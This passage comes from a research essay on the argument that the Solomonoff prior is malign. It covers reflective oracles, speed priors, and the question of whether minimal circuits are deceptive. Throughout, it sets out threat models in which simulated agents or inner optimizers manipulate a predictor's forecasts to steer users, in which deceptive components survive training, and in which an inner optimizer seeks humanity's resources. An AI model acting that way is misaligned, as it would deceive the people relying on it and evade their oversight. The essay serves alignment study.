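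Gillen adds that the prior could be computable from the start. We could build it from a finite set of programs that all halt, including some that simulate universes with clever agents. This removes the paradoxes of uncomputability, but the predictor still has to run those simulations, which would take a finite amount of computation far beyond what any user could carry out.

### What reflective oracles settle

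Christiano has worked on reflective oracles, a tool for this kind of self-reference. A reflective oracle answers questions about what a program will output, even if that program consults the oracle. An ordinary oracle would fail on a program that queries it about the program's own output and then outputs the opposite bit. A reflective oracle can answer such a program with 0 or 1 at random, each half the time. The program then also outputs each bit half the time, so the oracle's probabilities are correct.

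Reflective oracles exist for much the same reason that games have equilibria. In rock-paper-scissors, no single move is stable, but choosing among all three with equal probability is. With a reflective oracle, we can define a prior over programs whose inhabitants consult that same prior, so self-reference alone doesn't make the malign scenario contradictory.

It is less clear that agents could send a message through such a prior. A commenter in the debate with nostalgebraist doubted it, because the message depends on the oracle's answer and the answer depends on the message. If the agents defy the oracle, the consistent solution is noise. If they go along with it, there are many consistent solutions, and the definition doesn't determine which one the oracle gives. Gillen replied that narrowing the possibilities already conveys information. If the agents have $2^{100}$ possible actions and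 only two are consistent, narrowing them to those two conveys 99 bits. The commenter conceded that equilibria can narrow down actions. Both sides wanted a formal model, but neither had one.

Even a favorable model would leave the practical question open, because a reflective oracle that covers all programs is itself uncomputable. The oracle makes the idealized argument more coherent but no closer to applying to a predictor that runs on a computer.

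### Approximations that never agree

Sterkenburg shows that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of the Solomonoff prior for some choice of universal machine and time limit. We can design the machine so that this predictor is the only program it runs within the limit. An approximation can therefore contain no agents, or be completely controlled by one. Both sides of this debate tend to picture the computable substitute as a slightly inaccurate Solomonoff prior, but we learn little from calling it an approximation. Even if the true prior is malign, it doesn't follow that its approximations are.

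In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Sven Neth finds a related problem with convergence. Solomonoff priors based on different programming languages disagree at first, but each gives positive probability to everything that the others do. Bayesian learners with this property almost surely come to agree as they see the same data. Computable approximations have no such guarantee. For every computable prior, Putnam's construction produces a computable infinite sequence that has probability zero under that prior but may have positive probability under another computable prior.

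For instance, suppose that prior A treats every bit as a fair coin toss, and prior B puts half its weight on A and half on the hypothesis that every bit is 0. After ten zeros in a row, B gives a probability of 99.95% to another zero, while A still gives 50%. As the zeros continue, B's probability that they will go on forever approaches 1, while A's stays at 0. Neth relies on a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart, which shows that if one prior gives a positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give a positive probability to the two priors moving toward maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

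Neth uses this against two replies that defenders of Solomonoff prediction give to critics. They say that the prior's dependence on the programming language doesn't matter because the differences disappear with enough data, and that we can use approximations since nobody can compute the prior itself. They can't rely on both replies, because the differences between approximations may never disappear. We could admit only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but then we would give up on some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff prediction was supposed to avoid.

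Neth isn't concerned with malign priors, but the result makes the agents' task harder, because there is no single computable prior for them to target. They have to know which approximation a user runs, including its time limit and shortcuts, because a program with a lot of weight in one approximation may have none in another. The result also means that the user can't count on more data to correct a bad choice of approximation.

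### Who pays for the agents' computation

The agents need computing power of their own, even if the predictor's is unlimited. Xu calls this objection the computational burden. The agents could use this power for things they value directly, such as simulating happy copies of themselves, and might decide that this is a better use of it than influencing other universes.

Xu answers that the amount of computation needed is more or less fixed, while there are many universes to influence. Some agents will also live in universes with far more computing power than the universes they target, and may need only a little of it to predict them. Xu concedes that more computation is needed if the way people use the prior depends on precise historical details. According to a reply elsewhere in the debate, exact historical simulation is the hardest part, but this difficulty probably wouldn't protect an AI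 that only reasons about what the prior contains, because such an AI can't tell whether a simulation is historically exact any better than the simulators can.

With a computable predictor, the user also has to do this computation. The agents' evolution, their study of other universes and their simulation of the user all take place within the runtime of one program. The agents can do this work once for a million users, but each user still has to run the whole program. Xu's point that the amount of work is fixed helps explain why the agents might bother, but it doesn't make their program practical for a user to run.

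nostalgebraist also questions the motive. If the users of the prior are themselves inside programs, they are in the same position as the agents. Each side would then prefer a world where nobody manipulates the prior, and each can expect the other to reason alike, so restraint would be the natural outcome. The argument needs something to separate the manipulators from their victims. One commenter suggests that naivety is enough, since some users might trust whatever the prior tells them. If there are no such users, the commenter adds, it is because their designers had already thought of the attack.

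### Kosoy's three conditions

Vanessa Kosoy's version of the attack never relied on unlimited computation. It requires a bias toward simple explanations, hypotheses stated in terms of the predictor's own observations, and enough reasoning power for what Kosoy calls metacosmology, the study of which civilizations arise in simple universes and what they would simulate. Every powerful predictor needs a bias toward simplicity, so Kosoy expects speed priors and neural networks to be vulnerable too.

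Kosoy explained the trouble with the second condition to Daniel Filan in the AXRP episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. The AI might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and that a constant of nature then changes. A physicist would find this absurd, because covering a camera with a towel shouldn't affect the laws of nature. But if the hypotheses are about what the camera records, "all pixels black" is a very short description, so the absurd hypothesis is only slightly longer than the sensible one. Simulators benefit from the same flaw because their bridge rules are shorter.

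The argument works even if the predictor never runs the simulators' universe. A critic objected that running a hypothesis smarter than the predictor would be wasteful, and Kosoy replied that the predictor only reasons about the attackers and infers what they would do. This avoids most of nostalgebraist's slowdown, which comes from simulating everything step by step.

The third condition nevertheless requires computation. In Kosoy's fable, the godlike being can estimate only some overall statistics of the civilizations that simple universes produce. These estimates can steer a decision only if they are good enough to identify what the simulators want, and nobody knows how much computation that takes. One commenter couldn't imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this type. Kosoy attributes this to our ignorance of metacosmology, and asks us to imagine that metacosmology had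 explained the exact values of certain physical constants when nothing else could. A predictor with little computing power might therefore be safe because it lacks the necessary insight. Kosoy warns against relying on this, since the protection disappears as predictors improve.

Kosoy would rather remove the second condition. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, hypotheses describe the universe from the outside. The agent looks for places in that universe where its own source code is running and compares the inputs the code receives there with what it observes, so it no longer needs a separate bridge rule for each hypothesis. Kosoy says some malign hypotheses would remain but lose their astronomical advantage, so a simpler safeguard could handle them, such as acting only when the plausible hypotheses agree. A critic replied that this safeguard fails once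 malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999% of the probability. For it to work, the honest hypothesis would have to be within about 30 bits of the malign ones, and the critic doubted that removing bridge rules would bring it that close.

### Matolcsi's oracle

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, starts with a thought experiment and brings in Solomonoff induction only at the end. Humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that always gives its honest best prediction. A neighboring alien civilization demands territory, and people ask the Oracle how likely the President is to approve of the decision ten years from now if they go to war, and how likely if they give in. By any normal calculation, war looks better, because humanity would win and the demands are unjust. Then the Oracle considers the philosopher Nick Bostrom's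 argument that it may well be in a simulation.

Some invented numbers show how this can reverse the forecast. Suppose that in the real world there is a 90% chance that the President would approve of war and a 20% chance that the President would approve of giving in. Suppose the Oracle estimates that 99% of the situations that look like this one are simulations, run by someone who wants humanity to give in, where the President always regrets war and always approves of giving in. The Oracle's honest forecast is then 0.9% approval for war and 99.2% for giving in. People who trust it will give in, even though they are in the real world.

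This Oracle only has to believe that somebody runs such simulations. It doesn't have to run every program or wait for a civilization to evolve inside a hypothesis. In Matolcsi's version, the simulators therefore do the computation instead of the predictor, and they need enough of it to make simulated cases outnumber real ones. The amount depends partly on the Oracle, because a simulation only has to pass the checks that the Oracle can make. A tighter limit on the predictor's computation reduces the computation needed to fool it, which is the opposite of the limit's effect in nostalgebraist's version.

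The Oracle also needs a view of what the simulators want. A commenter on Wyeth's post considers this step in Christiano's argument invalid, because simulators could have any values, so we can't infer what they would reward from learning that we are in a simulation. Wyeth replied that a predictor could work out their values if only one universe of this kind mattered, although this might be difficult in practice, and that if there were many, they might still have enough in common to push in the same direction. The objection applies equally to the arguments of Kosoy and Matolcsi. Limited reasoning power protects the predictor most at this step, because an Oracle that suspects a simulation but can't guess its purpose has no reason to change its forecast in any particular direction.

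### Predictors that imitate people

An imitation learner is a model that learns to predict what a person would do, and then does it. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even very advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever taken control of humanity, so a model that did so would be a very poor imitation. They then answer six arguments for the opposite view, most of which involve a program inside the learner taking over its behavior.

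Cohen and Hutter answer Christiano with a version of the honest program that makes the anthropic update itself. It draws a world directly from those that are important and exploitable, without simulating agents who do so. Both versions have to specify which world was drawn and where in it the data comes from, so the agents only add to what must be specified. The agents would also have to be unusual, because they must be willing to spend resources on a scheme whose results they can never verify. Christiano's usual answer is that a simple universe may be shorter to specify than a written definition. This works only if the universe can run long enough for its inhabitants to arrive at the definition, so a limit on runtime favors Cohen and Hutter's argument. The direct version also takes a lot of computation, because it has to find the important worlds, and a tight limit would exclude both versions.

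In another of the six arguments, which goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the limit on computation creates the inner optimizer. Unlike an unlimited predictor, a limited one can't consider everything, so it has to choose what to consider, and choosing well may require a component that pursues the goal of accurate prediction. This component might realize that it could predict better with all of humanity's resources, and try to seize them.

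Cohen and Hutter accept that such a component might exist, and ask how it would model the effects of its own actions. So far, its choices have only affected what the predictor computes next, and its task ends when the prediction is output. The simplest model that fits this experience is one in which its actions influence only that computation. The component may know a great deal about the Earth, because it has to predict people, but a model in which its choices also change the Earth needs extra parts that no past observation supports. A computer can affect the outside world in unintended ways, for instance if a calculation disturbs the hardware, but a component with the simpler model has no reason to look for these effects. The argument is less secure if the component also has goals about later predictions and the learner's outputs affect its future data, because the component would then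 have both a reason to look for outside effects and some evidence of them.

Cohen and Hutter also consider a deceptive model inside a neural network. For the network to imitate people well during training, some part of it must work out what a person would do. The scheming part only has to approve the result every time, so they argue that training should replace it with a constant or put its parameters to better use, such as spotting exceptions. The schemer's intelligence doesn't protect it, because any choice other than approval makes the imitation worse, and even when it approves, the training step will almost certainly change its parameters. If the two parts share parameters, training should gradually specialize these for imitation, much as a network that learned to identify both images and music loses its ability to identify music once it trains on images alone. Cohen and Hutter don't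 consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on the architecture.

It also assumes that the scheming part contributes nothing to accuracy. Gillen's malign hypothesis, by contrast, gains its weight by predicting more efficiently than the alternatives. If a network's best predictions came from a component that reasons toward goals of its own, training would tend to keep that component, at least until it found an equally accurate replacement.

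## Priors that penalize runtime

The agents in Christiano's argument get their weight from programs that can run for an enormous time without penalty, so an obvious remedy is a prior that penalizes runtime. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed one long before the argument appeared, for a different reason. The Solomonoff prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which didn't match his idea of simplicity. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) therefore proposed a prior in which all data that take more than $t$ steps to compute have a total probability of at most about $1/t$.

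### Two definitions

Schmidhuber's definition starts from FAST, a procedure that runs all programs side by side in phases. In phase $i$, it runs every program of at most $i$ bits, and a program of $\ell$ bits gets $2^{i-\ell}$ steps. A 10-bit program gets one step in phase 10, two in phase 11 and 1,024 in phase 20. A program therefore finishes by phase $i$ exactly when its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its runtime is at most $i$. The speed prior of a string $x$ is

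$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $p \to_i x$ means that program $p$ prints $x$ in phase $i$. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) explains this with the monkey at the computer. The monkey now has to type a maximum runtime before it types the program, and if the program takes longer than that, the output is empty.

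Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a simpler version:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling the runtime halves a program's weight, and so does adding one bit to its length. The exchange rate is therefore one bit per doubling, and most arguments about speed priors depend on it.

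Schmidhuber's prior penalizes length more heavily relative to runtime. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, it equals the same sum with $2^{-2\ell(p)}$ in place of $2^{-\ell(p)}$. Each extra bit of length therefore divides a program's weight by four, as two doublings of runtime would. The slow 100-bit program and the fast 130-bit program compared earlier have equal weight under the simpler prior, but under Schmidhuber's, the slow one has about a billion times the weight of the fast one, as it does under the Solomonoff prior.

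AI safety researchers use the term "speed prior" more loosely. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* also applies it to penalties on circuit size and depth.

### What the theorems guarantee

Filan and colleagues prove that the simpler prior predicts well whenever the data come from a source whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data). Suppose each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1. Let $L_\mu$ be the expected total loss over $n$ predictions of a predictor that knows the true source, and $L_S$ that of a predictor that uses the speed prior. Then

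$$L_S - L_\mu \le 2D_n + 2\sqrt{L_\mu D_n}$$

where $D_n$ grows only as fast as $\log n$. If the source is deterministic, $L_\mu$ is zero, and the predictor makes at most a logarithmic number of errors.

The deterministic case shows why. A program of length $\ell$ that runs for $t$ steps now has weight $2^{-\ell}/t$, so by the bound on the weighted average, the predictor's total loss in bits is at most $\ell + \log_2 t$. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the data and needs $n^2$ steps to print $n$ bits. After a million bits of data, the total loss is at most 1,000 bits under the Solomonoff prior and at most 1,040 under the speed prior. Penalizing runtime therefore reduces accuracy very little here. However, bounds on total loss don't exclude malign programs, because one wrong prediction at an important moment adds hardly anything to the total.

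For Schmidhuber's prior, Filan and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound only for deterministic sequences. Their proof gives only a trivial bound for random data, because the prior doubles the penalty on program length. A program that reproduces a series of coin tosses has to read each result as input, so the prior penalizes it by two bits per toss when one would be enough. Filan and colleagues suspect that no good bound holds in this case.

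The two priors also differ in how long they take to compute:

| | Schmidhuber's prior | Simpler prior |
|---|---|---|
| Good prediction of random data | Unproven | Proved |
| Time to approximate on any string of $n$ bits | Exponential in $n$ | Doubly exponential in $n$ |
| Polynomial time for every string | Impossible | Impossible |
| Time on a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | Polynomial | Exponential |

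The simpler prior takes longer to compute than Schmidhuber's because it gives long programs more weight. There can be about $2^k$ programs of $k$ bits, and if each only reads and prints its own code, it has a weight of $2^{-k}/k$. Their total weight is then about $1/k$, which shrinks so slowly that the computation has to include very long programs before it can ignore the rest. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the same group has a total weight of only $2^{-k}/k$.

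The impossibility proof uses Putnam's construction, which makes each bit of a sequence the opposite of the one the prior predicts. If a program could approximate either prior in polynomial time, this sequence would also take polynomial time to compute. The prior should then make only a logarithmic number of errors on the sequence, yet it would be wrong on every bit. Speed priors are computable, unlike the Solomonoff prior, but they are still harder to compute than the sequences they are guaranteed to predict well.

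Another theorem shows that if some program prints the first $n$ bits of a sequence in $f(n)$ steps, then programs whose runtime grows faster than $f(n)$ eventually contribute a vanishing share of the weight. This may not cover a simulated universe, because most of its extra steps may come before its first output. If it runs for $10^{120}$ steps before that output and then takes as many steps per bit as the honest program, its runtime doesn't grow any faster, so the theorem doesn't apply, and its disadvantage shrinks as the data get longer.

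### The price of a universe

Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* gives an estimate we can use for the number of steps in a universe. In quantum mechanics, the maximum number of elementary operations a system can perform per second is proportional to its energy. Lloyd applies this limit to all the matter within the cosmic horizon, over the time since the Big Bang, and gets about $10^{120}$ operations on $10^{90}$ bits.

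At one bit per doubling, a program that runs for $10^{120}$ steps pays

$$\log_2 10^{120} \approx 399 \text{ bits.}$$

Xu estimates that a predictor will have seen a million bytes of data, or eight million bits, before an important decision. The penalty for simulating a whole universe is about 400 bits, or 0.005% of that data. Under Schmidhuber's prior, this penalty is equivalent to only about 200 bits of program length. An honest program that simulates our universe also incurs this penalty, so it cancels out between two simulations of similar size.

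The runtime penalty matters more when the simulation competes with an honest program that takes a shortcut. If the shortcut needs $10^{20}$ steps, its penalty is 66 bits, which is 332 bits less than the simulation's. Xu estimated that the agents gain only 30 or 40 bits from the anthropic update, so they would also need a much shorter program than the honest one. This is quite possible, since a good shortcut may take many thousands of bits to write down.

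The 399-bit penalty may also be far too low for a universe like ours. Lloyd's figure is a minimum for simulating it on a quantum computer, while the programs in a speed prior run on an ordinary machine. The known general methods for simulating a quantum system on such a machine take exponentially many steps in the size of the system. For $10^{90}$ bits, this could mean something like $2^{10^{90}}$ steps and a penalty of about $10^{90}$ bits, which no amount of data would make up for. A universe with simple non-quantum laws, such as the Game of Life, avoids this slowdown. The penalty could therefore be much larger for the honest simulation than for the agents' universe.

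### A budget instead of a penalty

Anyone who wants to use a speed prior has to run the programs, which gives a very different result. Suppose a user can afford $10^{27}$ steps, or about $2^{90}$, and runs FAST. Filan and colleagues calculate that the first $k$ phases take

$$2^{k+1}(k-1) + 2$$

steps. The user can complete phase 82 and runs out during phase 83. A 128-bit program, the size Xu guessed for a universe with agents, doesn't get its first step until phase 128, and the phases before that take about $4 \times 10^{40}$ steps. If the program needs $10^{120}$ steps, it finishes in phase 527, after about $5 \times 10^{161}$ steps in all. As a formula, the speed prior gives this program a small disadvantage. As a procedure with a realistic budget, it never starts the program.

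The budget also excludes nearly everything a user would want, because few useful predictors fit in 82 bits, or about ten characters of text. This limit on length comes from trying all programs blindly. Gradient descent instead finds networks that take billions of bits to describe, so a real learner could reach a 128-bit malign program, or a far longer one. The limit on runtime is more robust, because a learner with $10^{27}$ steps can't run a program that needs $10^{120}$, however it searches.

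A realistic compute budget therefore protects the user from agents that have to evolve inside a simulated universe. It doesn't protect against a fast program that contains a reasoner directly, so the remaining risk depends on how much weight the prior gives such programs.

### Demski's argument for a tie

Abram Demski (2018), in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?*, argues that an inner optimizer can't have more weight under a speed prior than the answer it would find. Demski calls the argument "very fake" and hopes it might inspire real mathematics. The argument assumes that an agent can be intelligent only by searching through possibilities by brute force or by having built-in knowledge, each bit of which halves the search time.

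Suppose a prior penalizes each program by its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its runtime, and the answer to a problem is one of $2^{50}$ possibilities. A program that contains the answer needs 50 bits to store it. A program that tries every possibility needs about $2^{50}$ steps, which also adds 50 bits to its penalty. With 20 bits of built-in knowledge, only $2^{30}$ possibilities remain, and the penalty is $20 + 30 = 50$ bits. Every split between knowledge and search gives the same total, but the search also needs code, so an agent that searches can at best match the penalty of a program that stores the answer.

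Demski concludes from this that a speed prior gives inner optimizers no advantage if all intelligence is search, even though that is the case where they would seem hardest to avoid. The problem is worse if some kinds of intelligence are not search and we don't know what they all are. An inner optimizer could then be smarter than the outer search that selects it, and the outer search would favor it for that reason.

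A commenter on Demski's post gives a counterexample, a system of linear equations in which every unknown is 0 or 1 and addition wraps around, so that $1 + 1 = 0$. With 1,000 unknowns, brute force has to try up to $2^{1000}$ combinations, and storing the solution takes 1,000 bits. Gaussian elimination uses one equation to remove an unknown from all the other equations, and repeats this until it has the solution. This takes about $1{,}000^3$ steps, which is a runtime penalty of about 30 bits. The code is short and doesn't grow with the number of unknowns, so it can have far more weight than the stored solution.

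The assumption fails here because a few lines of code that exploit the structure of the problem save hundreds of bits of search. The same commenter finds the assumption more plausible for NP-hard problems, which have no known fast general method. But if intelligence were like that, every intelligent agent would need an enormous description, and no method would find one faster than brute force. The commenter thinks it's more likely that the model is bad.

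Another commenter tests the assumption on humans, whom Demski describes as smart searchers with advice in their genes. By this commenter's count, the genome holds about 4 billion bits. All the neuron firings in human history come to around $10^{36}$ steps, which adds only 120 bits. People should then be unable to produce anything more improbable than this total allows. Yet 20 gigabytes of human writing is 160 billion bits, and the commenter estimates that more than half of it is far from random. One reply is that the advice could be a short learning algorithm, whose output can look much more improbable than it is. A species that wrote 20 gigabytes of the letter "a" would need only a few bits of advice. This answers the objection to the claim about genes, but it is inconsistent with the idea that each bit of knowledge saves exactly one bit of search.

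The tie also depends on there being only one answer to find. If a program must solve 1,000 separate problems whose answers take 20 bits each, storing the answers takes 20,000 bits. Searching for all of them takes $1{,}000 \times 2^{20}$ steps if answers are easy to check, and a logarithmic penalty on that runtime adds only about 30 bits to the length of the search code. Search comes out ahead because the program can reuse the same code for every problem. This is the advantage of inner search in diverse environments that Hubinger and colleagues described, and a logarithmic penalty hardly reduces it.

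### Programs that do science

A longer exchange on the same question took place in 2019 under Michael Cohen's post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. Cohen, who later wrote the argument about imitation learners with Hutter, proposed an agent that answers questions for a human operator sealed in a room. The agent acts on the most probable model of its world, under a prior with an adjustable penalty for computation. Cohen later replaced the penalty with a limit on memory. He offered prizes for good comments, and the largest, $120, went to Wei Dai for explaining how simulated aliens could predict accurately and still have a short description.

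Dai argues that if the true model of the world takes exponential time to run because it simulates quantum physics, the runtime penalty may keep it from becoming the leading hypothesis for a very long time. Dai suggests that the leading hypothesis in the meantime could be an alien superintelligence that runs efficiently on an ordinary computer and invents its own fast methods for predicting the operator. At some point, it would use its predictions to manipulate the operator.

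Cohen replies that the aliens must be running some prediction algorithm A. Simulating aliens who decide to run A, and who later turn on the user, is slower than running A alone, so the prior should favor A. Dai answers that the aliens' program may be much shorter, because writing out a fast method for predicting a human could take far more bits than specifying a reasoner with a motive to invent one. Dai compares this to a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets it to another star is probably a general intelligence with some goal that requires the trip, because a list of solutions to every problem on the way would be far longer.

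Paul Christiano compares the lengths of two programs. Suppose the laws of physics take $n$ bits to specify, and a fast approximation of them takes $N$ bits, where $N$ is much larger. A program that contains the approximation needs all $N$ bits, while one that "does science" needs $n$ bits plus the code for a scientist, and then derives the approximation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the approximation takes 100,000 bits and runs for $2^{40}$ steps. The laws take 1,000 bits and the scientist 5,000, and the research and prediction together take $2^{100}$ steps. With a penalty of one bit per doubling of runtime, the total is 100,040 bits for the program with the approximation and 6,100 for the one with the scientist. The prior favors the scientist by almost 94,000 bits, because its longer runtime adds only 60. Reversing this would require a penalty of over 1,500 bits per doubling.

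Cohen objects that the comparison is unfair because a scientist has already learned from observations, so the speed prior should be updated on the same observations before the two are compared. Christiano answers that a scientist who knows the laws can judge an approximation by how closely it follows them, before testing it on a single observation, and that this kind of reasoning isn't an update on data. The right approximation is long, so a speed prior without such a reasoner gives it a tiny weight at first and can favor it only after updating on enough data.

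Cohen and Christiano agree that a speed prior includes programs that do science, but disagree about whether these are dangerous. Cohen argues that "do science" is shorter than "do science, then turn on the user". Christiano thinks almost any reasoner with goals of its own would do science for instrumental reasons, with perhaps a few extra bits needed for it to understand its situation. He asks Cohen for a concrete method of finding good approximations that isn't longer or slower than some such reasoner. Cohen doesn't have a complete algorithm, but notes that the most useful algorithms people know have short descriptions, and expects a powerful heuristic search to be one of them. The disagreement depends mainly on whether such a method exists, and nobody in the discussion had a program whose length and speed could be measured.

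A runtime penalty helps less than Cohen hoped. Cohen is 97% confident that running an algorithm on a simulated computer at least doubles its runtime, and 75% confident that simulating a universe with life in it makes a program drastically slower. But at the usual rate, doubling the runtime adds a penalty of only one bit. Christiano also suggests that if the program simulating the aliens' physics has a bug, they could avoid the slowdown by using the bug to run their own code directly on the predictor's machine. Cohen's design doesn't allow this, because each model is a separate machine with fixed rules. Dai answers that a reasoner with the innermost loop of the prediction algorithm built in would still get most of the speed for a few extra bits.

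Dai also notices that the penalty in Cohen's design applies only once, while an advantage in accuracy grows with every episode. The agent therefore ends up with the most accurate model however strong the penalty is. The simpler speed prior behaves similarly. A model that starts 399 bits behind but predicts each observation 0.001 bits better catches up after 399,000 observations. The penalty delays the selection of slow models and can decide between equally accurate ones, which is what Cohen wanted from it. Cohen also relies on the agent using a single model, so that a malign program has to rank first to be used. If the agent used a weighted average of models instead, Cohen would expect a team of malign programs with a fiftieth of the weight to be dangerous.

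The scientist's lead would also shrink if honest programs could use existing knowledge. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) measures description length relative to all the information a predictor can already access. For example, a program with an internet connection can specify the full text of *Hamlet* with a short download command. An honest program could likewise refer to a fast approximation that human scientists have already published, using a few hundred bits instead of 100,000. The paper doesn't discuss malign programs, and this approach wouldn't help with approximations that nobody has found yet.

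### Stronger penalties

Christiano thinks the only good arguments that a speed prior avoids these reasoners concern the limit where runtime is all that counts and description length is irrelevant. How strong the penalty has to be depends on how hard the physics is to compute. Evan Hubinger (2022), in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, explains what goes wrong near that limit. With a strong enough penalty on runtime, the winner is a lookup table that has memorized the training data and can't predict anything else. (A commenter points out that a table isn't always fastest. To report whether a number is odd, a circuit needs only its last bit, whereas finding an entry in a table takes longer as the table grows.)

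Milder penalties can also lead to poor generalization. Hubinger imagines a learner that predicts how spheres bounce around in a box. During training, each sphere collides only with its neighbors. The simplest program checks every pair of spheres for collisions, but a faster one checks only neighbors. Both fit the training data, but the faster program fails as soon as the spheres mix. Hubinger notes that more varied training data would fix this example.

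Hubinger also doubts that a prior should favor speed if it is meant to predict the physical world. The equations of the standard model of particle physics fit on one page but are extremely hard to simulate, and there is no sign that nature follows a faster approximation instead. Favoring speed may work better for predicting things that evolved to save energy, such as brains.

A usable speed prior therefore has to balance runtime against description length, and nobody knows where the balance should be. Dai raised the same problem with Cohen's adjustable penalty: if the penalty is too strong, the agent is useless, and if it is too weak, the agent may be malign. Cohen suggested starting with a strong penalty and relaxing it slowly, but Dai replied that this works only if some range of penalties is both safe and useful, and if that range is wide enough not to overshoot. Hubinger thinks penalizing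 circuit size might avoid the problem, because the number of gates measures both how much a circuit computes and the length of its description, so there is no balance to adjust. In 2019, Christiano had also considered it an open question whether penalizing circuit size would avoid all problems of this kind.

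## Whether the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive

A penalty on circuit size counts every gate, including the gates an inner optimizer uses to reason about its situation. In his 2018 post *Open question*, Christiano suspected that selecting purely for computational efficiency would therefore exclude inner optimizers, because the fastest way to solve any particular problem wouldn't involve one. He asked whether this holds for Boolean circuits, whose gates combine bits with operations such as AND, OR and NOT, or whether the smallest circuit that predicts a person's behavior to a given accuracy could be an inner optimizer.

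Christiano didn't think the answer would matter much by itself, because almost all realistic training also favors short descriptions. Neural networks, for instance, reuse the same weights in many places. He chose the question because people have unusually strong intuitions about it, and he expected answering it to produce concepts that help with more important problems.

### Skipping the reasoning

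Suppose a circuit contains a deceptive agent. Some of its gates compute whether to predict well, and the rest make the predictions. The answer is yes on every input that counts during selection, so a constant "yes" can replace the gates that compute it, as in Cohen and Hutter's argument about the scheming part of a network. The new circuit is smaller, makes the same predictions on those inputs, and can never decide to predict badly. If the agent used a million gates to predict and 20,000 to decide whether to predict well, the original circuit was at least 20,000 gates larger than necessary.

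Christiano also explains the intuition by saying that if an agent solves the problem, the computation that solves it must happen inside the agent, so a smaller circuit that does only this computation should exist.

Both versions assume that the useful computation can be separated from the rest. An agent might use the same planning machinery to predict people and to pursue its own goals, in which case there may be no separate block of gates to delete. The circuit still wouldn't be the smallest if another could do the task with one fewer gate, but someone has to show that such a circuit exists.

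Cryptographic obfuscation makes the conjecture hard to prove. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can work out how it does so. The natural proof would give a procedure that takes any circuit containing an inner optimizer and returns a smaller circuit that solves the same problem. Christiano points out that no efficient procedure can do this if the inner optimizer is obfuscated, which rules out most of the obvious proof strategies. Trying every smaller circuit would work in principle but take far too long, because there are more than $10^{200}$ ways to wire up just 100 gates.

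This makes the conjecture harder to prove, but it isn't evidence against it. Obfuscation normally adds gates, so we have no particular reason to expect the smallest circuit to be obfuscated. Christiano would also have accepted a weaker result, an argument that captures why people worry about inner optimizers but clearly doesn't apply to the smallest circuit.

### Hubinger's reduction

Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that the conjecture is probably false because of meta-learning, or learning a procedure that learns a solution to each new task. For example, each task might supply some labeled images and require the label of a new one. People solve such tasks with machine learning, and the smallest circuit that handles many of them might do the same. It would read the labeled images, search for a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that fits them, and run that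 policy on the new image.

Hubinger describes each task by its possible states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of the starting states, how actions change the state, and the reward at each step. A policy's value is its expected total reward. A test $C(\pi, x)$ determines whether policy $\pi$ behaves deceptively in state $x$. The argument has five steps.

1. Take $N$ tasks for which the smallest circuit that reaches some average value is a learner, meaning that it searches for a policy and then runs it.

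2. Suppose that on one of these tasks, $T_{\text{bad}}$, the learner finds a deceptive policy and runs it.

3. Combine all the tasks into a single task $T^*$. It starts by picking one of the original tasks at random. The states of different tasks stay separate, no action leads from one task to another, and the rewards are the same as before.

4. The value of any circuit $\pi$ on the combined task is then its average value on the original tasks:

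$$V_{T^*}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_{T_i}(\pi)$$

A circuit therefore reaches the required value on $T^*$ exactly when it reaches the required average on the original tasks, so the same learner is the smallest circuit for both.

5. The states of $T_{\text{bad}}$ are also states of $T^*$, so the learner behaves deceptively on $T^*$. There is now a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

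The construction in steps 3 to 5 is just bookkeeping. The argument depends on these assumptions:

- The smallest circuit that does well across the tasks really is a learner.
- The learner finds a deceptive policy on at least one task.
- The standard is average performance, so a circuit can meet it and still behave badly in some states.
- The combined task resembles something a real system might face.

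Hubinger defends the last assumption by citing Ortega and colleagues, who argue that meta-learning can arise spontaneously when an agent with limited capacity learns from a single source of data. Any sufficiently diverse environment might therefore be enough.

Whether the learner finds a deceptive policy, as the argument assumes, depends on which policies a fast search tends to find. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger argues that the fastest search settles on policies it can reach quickly, and that these are likely to be simple, with short descriptions. The earlier arguments that simplicity favors inner optimizers would then apply to the inner search, even though the outer search selects for small circuits. Hubinger adds that if real-world data mostly follow simple patterns, a good learner has to favor simple policies anyway.

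One commenter noticed that the proof doesn't depend on the meaning of "deceptive". We could replace $C$ with a test for playing chess badly, and every step would still work. The proof also doesn't assume that the circuit performs a search. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. The converse is trivial, because a set can consist of one task. The two open problems are therefore equivalent, and the proof alone doesn't settle either. Hubinger agreed that the result is more general, but replied that the story about learning is meant to explain why anyone should expect the premises to be true.

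### Stored policies against a learner

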